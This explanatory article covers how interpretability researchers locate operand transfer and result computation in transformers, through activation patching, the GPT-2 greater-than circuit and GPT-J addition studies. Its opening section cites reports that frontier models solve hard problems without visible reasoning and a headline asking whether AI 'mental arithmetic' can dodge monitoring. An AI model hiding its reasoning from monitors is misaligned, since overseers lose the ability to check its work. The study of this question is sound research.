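# Where Transformers Move Operands and Compute Results When They Do Arithmetic

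## What does it mean to locate a step of arithmetic inside a transformer?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes its input through a stack of similar layers. A transformer learns arithmetic from text, not from rules written by programmers, and after enough training it will usually continue the prompt "25 + 7 =" with "32". If it answers without writing out intermediate steps, the whole calculation takes place in a single forward pass, meaning that the input goes through the layers once, from first to last.

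Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can understand. Since 2023, researchers in the field have used small sums as a test case because the answers are easy to check and changing one number in the prompt changes the correct answer predictably. What a model can do without writing anything down also matters for oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student 6 minutes at most.

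Adding 25 and 7 takes two steps. The first, operand transfer, moves information about both operands to the position in the prompt from which the model predicts the answer. The second, result computation, turns that information into information about the answer. Locating either step means naming the layer, the kind of component and the position in the prompt where it happens. A network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, are not labelled, so any claim about where a step happens has to rest on an experiment, and experiments differ in what they can establish.

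### From the prompt to the prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model handles. "25 + 7 =" typically becomes four tokens: "25", "+", "7" and "=". The model predicts the answer from the position of the final token, "=". An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the model then keeps one running vector per position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

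Each layer, also called a block, has two parts that write to the residual stream: a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The two additions draw on different inputs. The attention term $a_t^{(l)}$ is a function of the vectors at positions 1 to $t$. The MLP term $m_t^{(l)}$ is a function of the vector at position $t$ alone.

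An attention head at the "=" position assigns a weight to every position up to and including its own, and the weights sum to one. It takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the output to the residual stream at "=". If nearly all the weight falls on "25", the head writes a transformed copy of what the residual stream held at "25". Once the weights are fixed, the operation is linear. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so an experimenter can intervene on one head without changing the others in that layer. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get the activations of many neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The nonlinearity makes MLP layers natural candidates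 for computing the result, though the architecture alone does not prove that they do.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an output matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. When the model answers correctly, "32" has the highest probability.

Operand information must pass through at least one attention head to reach the final token. This follows from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to show it. The vector at "=" starts out the same whatever numbers come before it, and an MLP layer receives only that vector. Without attention, every MLP layer would therefore produce the same output for "25 + 7 =" as for "14 + 9 =", and the model would make the same prediction for both. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer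 with no layers, which maps each token straight to a prediction and can learn only which tokens tend to follow which.

The architecture does not determine what route the numbers take to the final token or when the model adds them. These models are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama, in which each position can read from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. In "25+7=", the "25" position therefore cannot read the 7, but the "7" position can read both the 25 and the plus sign. A model could in principle compute the sum at the "7" position and move the result, 32, to "=", or it could copy the two operands to "=" separately and add them there. In both cases an attention head moves numerical information to the final token, so telling them apart requires a test that distinguishes operands from results.

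### Sequential and parallel blocks

The update equation does not settle what the MLP layer takes as its input, and here models differ. In a sequential block, attention writes first and the MLP layer works on the updated vector:

$$m_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)}\big)$$

In a parallel block both parts start from the same vector, the one the previous layer left behind:

$$m_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

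GPT-2 and the Llama models have sequential blocks, while GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the open Pythia family have parallel ones. Stolfo and colleagues give the parallel formula for all the models they study, including LLaMA 7B, which has sequential blocks.

If a head in layer 13 copies the 25 to the final token, the MLP in layer 13 can use it in a Llama model, but in GPT-J the first MLP that can use it is in layer 14. A one-layer lag between attention and MLP effects in GPT-J therefore comes from the architecture and is not evidence of how the model does arithmetic.

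### Why the numbers are single tokens

Tokenizers give frequent strings their own token and break rarer ones into pieces. The tokenizers in the early studies encode small integers as single tokens but split large ones. Stolfo and colleagues therefore draw operands and results from 1 to 300. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses numbers between 1 and 250 for addition and subtraction and between 1 and 23 for multiplication.

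A single-token operand enters the model at one position, so an experimenter can test when information about it moves to other positions. If the tokenizer split 4,817 into "48" and "17", the model would first have to combine the two parts, and the experimenter could no longer distinguish that step from the transfer of the number. A multi-token answer causes a different problem, because the model produces it over several forward passes and the first pass only has to determine the leading digits. Single-token numbers also help keep prompts the same length, which matters in experiments that copy activations from one prompt to another, because position 3 in one must correspond to position 3 in the other.

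Tokenization can also rule out answers that seem valid. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 model, sentences that stated an event's start year, such as 1732, and stopped after the "17" of its end year. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 whole, so "17" is never followed by "00" in the model's normal input. The researchers therefore excluded such years.

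The restriction reduces generality because it leaves only the simplest mental arithmetic and fits poorly with tokenizers that split every number into single digits.

### Experiments that replace activations

The main method is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another to see how the prediction changes. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs. The first run processes "25 + 7 =" and saves the model's activations. The second processes a comparison prompt, such as "14 + 9 =", and records the prediction, 23. The third processes "14 + 9 =" again but overwrites one component's output, such as that of the layer 20 MLP at the final token, with the saved version. If the prediction shifts from 23 towards 32, the saved output carried information about the first prompt that affects the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position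 shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the prediction.

Activations can be copied in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not equivalent. Denoising copies an activation from the original prompt into the comparison run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the comparison prompt into the original run, which tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Suppose the original prompt is "25 + 7 =", the comparison prompt is "14 + 9 =", and one head carries the first operand while another carries the second. Denoising only the first head should push the model towards 25 + 9 = 34, so the probability of 32 hardly changes and the head appears unimportant. Noising the same head pushes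 the model towards 14 + 7 = 21, so the probability of 32 collapses and the head appears essential.

Redundant parts create the opposite bias. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work, so noising a head that has a backup understates its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so only 30% of the original effect was visible. Evidence of sufficiency is also easy to over-interpret. A component late in the network receives the outputs of everything before it, so a late activation that restores "32" may only be passing on a sum that earlier layers computed.

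A patching result also depends on the comparison prompt, since the method traces only what differs between the two runs. Replacing "25 + 7 =" with "14 + 9 =" changes both the operands and the result, while replacing it with "14 + 18 =" changes the operands but keeps the result at 32. A component that carries only the result will show an effect with the first replacement but not the second, while a component that carries operands can show an effect with both. Stolfo and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish operand information from result information. Patching can miss an indispensable component that raises the logits of all numbers, because the component has the same effect in both runs.

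Instead of using a second prompt, some experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers concentrated the effects in particular MLP layers more sharply, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication the methods nearly agreed. On the year sentences in GPT-2 small, they identified largely different sets of attention heads, and the heads found with noise were a poor match for those that earlier studies had found with more elaborate methods. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, arguing that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training and may break the mechanism under study.

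The choice of metric matters too. The simplest is the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit of 32 minus the logit of 23, scaled so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the original behaviour in full. Probability cannot fall below zero, so once the comparison prompt has driven the chance of "32" close to zero, there is no room left for a component that works against the right answer to show itself. Stolfo and colleagues built a metric of their own from relative changes:

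$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{P^*(r)/P(r) + P(r')/P^*(r')}{2} - 1$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation (32), $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that received it (23), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of 32 from 0.0001 to 0.001, the first ratio is 10, though the model still almost never answers 32. If a patch raises it from 0.2 to 0.4, the first ratio is only 2. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-J experiment, they found the same pattern across layers, with extremely pronounced peaks, and traced the height of the peaks to dividing by a small pre-patch probability. Stolfo and colleagues had also tried a difference of log probabilities and reached the same conclusions. The layer at which such a curve peaks is therefore better evidence than how far the peak rises above the other layers.

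Another limit of plain patching is that changing a component's output also changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching confines the replacement to chosen connections. For example, Hanna and colleagues take the output that the layer 10 MLP in GPT-2 small produces on a different sentence and feed it directly to the logits, while layer 11 still receives the normal output. Any change in the prediction is then the MLP's direct effect, separate from its indirect effect through later components. (The "IE" in the formula of Stolfo and colleagues also stands for indirect effect, but there it covers all the influence of the prompt on the answer that runs through the component, by any path.) As with plain patching, the results depend on the comparison prompt and the metric. Path patching also takes a lot of compute, because the number of possible paths grows quickly with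 depth. Hanna and colleagues ran their search on 490 sentences, compared with 10,000 for their measurements of the model's behaviour.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, so it needs no partner prompt. Averaging removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. Averaged over thousands of additions, a head's output may still indicate that a number comes next, but it no longer favours 25 over any other operand. If the model can then no longer answer "25 + 7 =", it needed what that head supplied about this particular sum. What the average preserves depends on the prompts chosen, and an average over additions keeps everything that additions have in common. The averaged vector may also be one that no real prompt would produce, which is the same concern as with random noise, though usually milder.

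A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate or patch everything outside it and measure the share of the full model's performance that survives, called the circuit's faithfulness. Each study defines this measure slightly differently, so percentages from two papers are only roughly comparable. A circuit can also have high faithfulness and still include parts that are not needed. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, researchers typically test whether a collection of components is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one.

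### Experiments that read activations

Two other methods don't change the forward pass. The first is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. A researcher might collect the residual stream at "=" after a given layer for thousands of sums, train a probe to predict the result, and test it on sums left out of training. If a probe fails after layer 10 but another succeeds after layer 20, the result apparently became readable between those layers.

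Hanna and colleagues prefer interventions to probes because a probe can extract information that has no bearing on the model's behaviour. With addition, a probe can also compute the sum itself. Suppose the residual stream at the final token holds 25 along one direction and 7 along another, and the model has not yet combined them. Adding the two coordinates is a linear operation, so a linear probe has access to their sum $s$. If it gives each candidate answer $k$ the score $ks - k^2/2$, which is linear in $s$, the highest score always falls on $k = s$. The probe would correctly output 32 even though the model had only completed the operand transfer. A successful probe for a sum is therefore evidence of a result computation only if an intervention supports it.

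The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to see which tokens already score highest. If "32" scores highest for the vector at "=" after layer 20, the answer is present in the form that the output requires. The lens also works on the output of a single component. For a head that has copied the first operand, "25" might score highest, which would be a sign of transfer because 25 is not the answer. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it cannot learn to do the arithmetic itself.

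The logit lens can miss information that is not yet in output form. Elhage and colleagues observed that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A sum stored in those other dimensions would barely show up in the lens until a later layer converted it to output form. The model must therefore have computed "32" by the layer where it first appears, but may have done so much earlier.

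### Comparing models of different depth

Transformers differ in their number of layers, so a layer's index alone does not show how far through the model it is. Layer 20 is in the first third of an 80-layer model and does not exist in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Positions can be compared across models by relative depth, which is a layer's index, counted from zero, divided by the number of layers. Layer 9 of GPT-2 small, layer 21 of the 28-layer GPT-J and layer 24 of a 32-layer Llama model all have a relative depth of 0.75.

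The measure is coarse in small models. One layer equals about 0.08 in GPT-2 small and 0.03 in a model with 32 layers, so a gap of 0.05 between the two is not meaningful, being less than one layer of GPT-2 small. Papers also differ in whether they count layers from zero or from one, so a reader who overlooks this can misplace a step by one layer.

According to one influential hypothesis, all language models go through the same four stages across their layers, whatever their size or training. The arithmetic experiments can help decide whether models move operands and compute results in the layers this hypothesis would predict, or whether those layers vary by model and task.

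## How does GPT-2 small pick a year later than the one it was given?

In 2023 Hanna and colleagues published the first detailed circuit for a numerical task in a pre-trained language model. GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a two-digit number above 32. The only operand, 32, is several tokens before the end of the sentence, so the model has to move it to the final token and use it to favor later years.

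### The task and its score

The researchers generated 10,000 sentences from this template, using 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, the score is the probability difference

$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817, or 81.7%. The model's most likely continuation was a valid year every time.

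A model that always answered "99" would score well too. To rule this out, Hanna and colleagues also measured the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. The average difference was 6.0%, so GPT-2 small's output depends on the start year. Its probabilities drop again for years 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the events in its training text seldom lasted longer.

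### Tracing the circuit back from the output

For path patching, the researchers paired each sentence with a copy whose start year ends in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". On this copy, a component that raises the years after the start year raises nearly all years. Patching that output into the run on 1732 makes the component also support the wrong years from 02 to 32, which lowers the score. The more the score falls, the more the component matters along the patched path.

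Hanna and colleagues started at the output, patching the direct connection to the logits from each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time. The last four MLPs (8 to 11) and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, both counted from zero) had the largest effects.

The researchers then patched the paths into each of these four MLPs to find out which components supply them with the start year. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). At the final token, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year.

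An appendix traces the path back to the start-year position. The content the heads copy from there comes mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. The heads also attend less strongly to the start year when it ends in 01, so the comparison prompt changes their attention pattern as well as the content they copy. The content matters more, since patching it destroyed the circuit's performance, while patching the attention pattern reduced performance by 15%.

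To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers gave the circuit's paths the normal sentences and the rest of the model the 01 sentences. The score was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years at or before the start year than to later ones. Other circuits of similar size and location scored very poorly if they shared no heads or no MLPs with this one.

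### What the heads and MLP layers write

The logit lens shows which years each component's output favours. For a sentence about 1732, the output of the heads favours "32" above every other token. Since 32 is not a valid end year, the heads seem to be copying an operand rather than computing a result. MLP 8 also marks the start year without favouring the years after it, but the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour all the later years.

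Hanna and colleagues also separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later MLPs. The percentages show how much performance fell when they patched only the paths in question. Each percentage comes from a separate experiment, so they need not add up to 100.

| MLP layer | Direct effect | Indirect effect | What its output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | the start year |
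| 9 | 28% | 32% | all later years |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | all later years |
| 11 | its only effect | none possible | roughly the next 50 years |

MLP 8 therefore affects the output mainly through later layers, while MLP 10 mostly writes to the output directly. The transfer and the computation overlap in layer 9. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each layer, so MLP 9 can use what head 9.1 writes. The other six heads write before layer 9.

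### How ten neurons approximate "greater than"

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one at a time barely changes the score. The few that matter do not compute the comparison individually, for a reason that follows from how an MLP layer works. Neuron $i$ adds

$$a_i(s)\,w_i(y)$$

to the logit of year $y$. The activation $a_i(s)$ depends on the start year, but the output profile $w_i(y)$ is fixed by the model's weights. The neuron can scale its profile up or down, but it cannot move the profile's cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes.

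Several neurons with different cutoffs can together produce a cutoff that moves with the start year. Suppose one neuron boosts all years after 30 and is active for start years from 30 on, and another does the same at 60. If the start year is 65, both are active, so years after 60 get two boosts and years from 31 to 60 get one. The most boosted years then begin at 61, close to the start year. More neurons with other cutoffs would bring the combined cutoff closer to 65.

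The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one raises the logits of late years whatever the start year, and the tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century. But when Hanna and colleagues summed the contributions of the ten most important neurons, they got a rough greater-than pattern, and summing the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one. The logit lens ignores a normalization step just before the output, so they repeated the analysis of the top ten with path patching and found the same patterns with different magnitudes.

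It is less clear what information the neurons use. When the researchers reduced the input of MLP 8 to two dimensions with principal component analysis, the start years lay in order along a curve. Much of this order already exists in the token embeddings, and the relevant heads carry it to the final token. Removing those dimensions hardly changed performance, so the MLPs may not need this order to find later years. The researchers then removed all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs. The score fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, a smaller drop than we would expect if the comparison depended on this information alone. The model may also use nonlinear information about the year, or get it by other routes.

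### Where the circuit carries over and where it misfires

The circuit also works on prompts that don't use the wording "lasted from". With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges such as "$ 1732 to $ 17". It recovered only 67.8% on a bare list of rising numbers, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

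The same circuit runs on prompts that need the opposite answer. GPT-2 small wrongly continues "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" with numbers above 32, and it makes the corresponding mistake with years BC, which count down. In both cases the circuit accounted for more than 90% of the behaviour, and patching its parts improved the answers. Random lists of numbers also activate the circuit. After a short list, the model mostly predicts a number larger than the last one. This bias disappears only when the list reaches about 20 numbers.

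The model doesn't use this circuit on some other prompts where it would help. For example, given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32, using a different set of heads and MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic. The MLPs could be a lookup table that stores which years come after which, with the heads supplying the entry to look up. This would fit the model's failures on less-than prompts. The table would still be fairly flexible, since several kinds of sentence can activate it.

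### What a comparison can show about addition

Attention heads have to bring a number to the final token both in this task and in addition, so the operands should move in a similar way.

Picking a later year is easier than addition. With a start year of 32, 67 of the 100 two-digit continuations are valid, and a cutoff that is off by a year or two misclassifies only one or two of them. A neuron that boosts every continuation above 50 is useful here, but it could not help the model choose between 61 and 62 in a sum. GPT-2 small is poor at tasks that require one exact answer. Given a sequence that rises in equal steps, such as "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicts one more than the last number instead of two more.

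The comparison task also gives experimenters no way to change the operand while keeping the result fixed, because changing the start year always changes the set of valid answers. Addition does allow this, as with "25 + 7" and "14 + 18". The evidence that the heads carry the operand and MLPs 9 to 11 compute the result therefore comes mostly from the shapes of their logit-lens patterns. Because the task has only one operand, it also cannot show whether a model adds two numbers before or after they reach the final token.

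### Later re-tests of the circuit

Other researchers have since used the circuit as a benchmark for automated methods. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested an algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the chosen metric by less than a threshold. In one run it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit previously found by hand. They covered all five of its component types and included a path from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs.

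That success depended on the threshold. Conmy and colleagues scored how well the algorithm separated the manual circuit's connections from the rest across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.853 when it tracked the model's whole output distribution, but 0.461 when it tracked the probability difference, the metric behind the 68-connection result.

The manual circuit is also larger than it needs to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed about half of its connections without making it less faithful. The manual circuit failed all three of their strict tests: it did not match the full model's performance, the rest of the model still carried information about the task, and some of its connections were unnecessary. It was still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

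Shi and colleagues found that replacing activations with those from the 01 sentences did less damage throughout the model than in the circuit alone. The −36.6% is therefore weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary than it seems, since part of the fall after patching the circuit may come from mixing two start years in one run.

The MLPs outside the circuit seem to add little. According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), restoring all of them raises the circuit's score from 0.727 to 0.768. In *EAP-GP* (2025), circuits found with newer search methods retained about 93% to 100% of GPT-2 models' performance on this task with under 3% of the connections.

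Most automated methods for finding circuits ignore token positions, so they include a connection at every position or at none. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored connections separately at each position and needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. Small circuits were less faithful when the method treated the four digits of the start year as one unit than when it separated the last two, as expected if the heads read the year from those two digits. The team could not repeat the test on Llama-3-8B because its tokenizer does not suit the task.

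The individual connections have held up fairly well under a method that doesn't use patching. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ranked each component's inputs by how much they contributed in an ordinary forward pass. They checked four of the original claims about which components feed which. For each claim, at least one of the named sources ranked in the top four after they excluded the embedding and layer 0, which contribute heavily to everything. MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9 even without that exclusion. The connections from head 8.8 to MLP 8 and from MLP 8 to MLP 11 looked weak. However, the method measures contribution, not causal effect, so a low rank does not prove that a connection is unnecessary.

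Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied MLP 10 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer, trained to give the same output with few of its units, called features, active at once. The most important features of MLP 10 received the start year through head 9.1. Each was active for a certain range of start years and made the years that follow more likely, much like the heuristic neurons that later work found for addition problems. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more of the original layer's neurons. This supports the idea that MLP 10 sums partial rules and gives a simpler version of it, though the transcoder is an approximation and did not reach the full model's score.

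Some of the units involved may not be specific to years. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the MLP output weights into units and ranks them by their contribution to the task. In ordinary text, the top two units in layer 8 respond to quantities and measures, such as "for up to 12 months", according to a language model that summarized sample passages. This might help explain why the model also uses the circuit for prices, but nobody has tested the link.

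DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, has a similar layout. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that it keeps 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the task. The largest contribution to the output moves from layer 9, the tenth of GPT-2's twelve layers, to layer 4, the fifth of DistilGPT-2's six. The attention pattern of head 4.1 closely matches that of GPT-2's head 9.1, with a mean correlation of 0.945. DistilGPT-2 started from a copy of every other GPT-2 layer, so this is not an independent replication. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also use a different list of circuit heads, and they have not yet traced the causal path from the start year through head 4.1 to the output.

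## Where do larger models move operands and compute results?

In exact arithmetic, unlike in the greater-than task, an experimenter can change the operands without changing the result, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Stolfo and colleagues used this property in 2023 to trace where four models much larger than GPT-2 small move operands and compute results. They mainly studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and repeated the analysis on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had trained further on arithmetic.

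### The questions and the models' accuracy

Each question contained two numbers and one of the four basic operations, in one of six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" or "25 + 7 =". Two solved examples of the same operation preceded each question (a two-shot prompt) so that the models would get a fair share of the answers right. For GPT-J and Pythia, the researchers sampled 50 pairs of prompts for each combination of wording and operation, or 1,200 pairs in all, with numbers up to 300.

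GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, with accuracy ranging from 40.8% on division to 82.8% on multiplication. Pythia 2.8B reached 59.9%. LLaMA scored 97.2% and Goat 85.6%, but on much easier questions. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the researchers gave these two models only questions with single-digit results.

This set-up is simpler than most arithmetic people ask models to do. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, point out that with single-token numbers and an answer at the last position, the model hardly has to encode its input or decode its output.

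### Scoring a patch

The researchers scored each patch by its indirect effect, which is the average of the relative rise in the probability of $r$ and the relative fall in the probability of $r'$. Here $r$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the saved output, and $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that received it. The rise is divided by the probability of $r$ before the patch, and the fall is divided by the probability of $r'$ after it.

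Suppose we save the output from the run on "25 + 7 =", where $r$ is 32, and patch it into the run on "14 + 9 =", where $r'$ is 23. The patch raises the model's probability for 32 from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers its probability for 23 from 0.40 to 0.20. The relative rise is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.02 = 4 and the relative fall is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.20 = 1, so the indirect effect is 2.5.

A low starting probability inflates the score. If 32 had started at 0.002 and still ended at 0.10, the effect would have been 25. Absolute changes in probability also depend on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

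### Where patches change GPT-J's answer

Stolfo and colleagues patched the attention output and the MLP output of every layer, at every position in the prompt. In GPT-J, large effects appeared in three kinds of places:

- the first-layer MLP at the tokens of the two operands
- attention at the final token in layers 11 to 18, with a peak at layer 13
- the MLPs at the final token around layer 20, with a peak at layers 19 and 20

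The effect at the operands is unsurprising because the first MLP helps build the vectors that represent the numbers. The two prompts contain different numbers, so replacing the MLP's output at an operand effectively replaces that operand.

The other two sites suggest that attention brings the operands to the final token and that MLPs then compute the result. Attention peaks at a relative depth of 0.46 and the MLPs at about 0.7. The peaks are six layers apart, far more than the one-layer lag that GPT-J's parallel blocks would cause.

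When the researchers kept the numbers and changed the operation, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product, they found the same two sites at the final token, along with early MLPs at the word for the operation. The late MLP effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for each of the four operations and was larger for operations that GPT-J was better at.

These effects do not yet prove that the late MLPs compute anything. Attention could have delivered a finished sum that the MLPs merely pass on, or the MLPs could be handling operands that some later component combines.

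### Changing the operands but keeping the result

To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. They again saved a component's output on the first question and inserted it into the run on the second. Because the answers match, the only effect to measure is whether the patch disturbs the model's prediction of that answer.

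Patching a component that carries only the result should not change the answer, but patching one that carries an operand should disrupt it. The final token might then hold the 25 from one question and the 18 from the other, which add up to 43.

The late MLPs had a much smaller effect when the result stayed the same. The remaining effect was largest in layers 14 to 18, not in layers 19 and 20. The attention effect kept its shape and still peaked at layer 13. The MLPs in layers 19 and 20 therefore carry information about the result, while attention carries information about the operands. The MLP in layer 14 is the first that can use what attention writes in layer 13, so it makes sense that the MLPs just after that layer still respond to the operands.

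This is strong evidence against one route the architecture permits, in which the model adds the numbers at the second operand and moves only the sum. If attention moved only the sum, swapping its output between two questions with the same sum would have no effect. The control does not rule out a mixed case, in which some heads also carry partial information about the result.

The size of the drop needs care, because the score behaves differently in the control. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same number, with probability $P$ before the patch and $P^*$ after it, the formula for the indirect effect simplifies to

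$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{(P^*-P)^2}{2\,P\,P^*}$$

This score can't be negative, and it is very small for small disturbances. A patch that halves the probability of 32 scores 0.25, and one that lowers it by a tenth scores about 0.006. In the ordinary experiment, a patch that doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of the other scores 1. Some of the fall in the raw numbers therefore comes from the formula. The MLP peak moves while the attention peak stays in place, which is better evidence because it comes from comparing layers within the same experiment.

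As a second check that doesn't use the formula, the researchers counted how often a patch changed the model's top answer in the same-result pairs. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, as we would expect if the model had solved the first question and the patch carried over its result. Patches at layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is consistent with the patch mixing operands from the two questions.

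### The late MLPs' share in four models

To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues defined the relative importance of a set of MLPs, $\mathcal{M}^*$, within the set of all MLPs at all positions, $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathrm{RI}(\mathcal{M}^*) = \frac{\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}^*}\log(\mathrm{IE}(m)+1)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\log(\mathrm{IE}(m)+1)}$$

They applied it to the MLPs in the second half of the model, at the final token. The logarithm keeps a few extreme effects from dominating the total, and expressing the result as a share removes differences in overall scale.

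| Model | Share when the results differ | Share when the result is the same | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% | 89% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% | 84% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% | 87% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% | 79% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% | 78% |

The share falls steeply in every row, so the pattern does not depend on one model or on the use of digits. It also appears in LLaMA, whose blocks are sequential. Goat started from LLaMA's weights, so the four models are not independent cases. The LLaMA and Goat figures cover only single-digit results. The measure leaves out attention, so the table cannot show how important the transfer is compared with the computation.

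### Retrieving a number and recalling a fact

Predicting a number is not enough to make the late MLPs important. GPT-J correctly answered 86.7% of questions of the form "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", where the answer is a number that the model only has to find in the prompt. The strongest MLP effects were at the tokens naming the item in question, with a weaker site at the final token in layers 14 to 20. The late MLPs' share of the effect was only 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic.

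The second comparison used facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. The two prompts in each pair differed only in their subject. The late MLPs' share was 4.2%, and most of the effect came from early layers at the subject's tokens. This fits earlier work suggesting that models look up facts in early MLPs at the subject's position.

The contrast makes sense because a fact about Paris depends on one subject, so a model can look it up at the position of "Paris" and then move the answer. To add two numbers at different positions, the model first has to bring them together.

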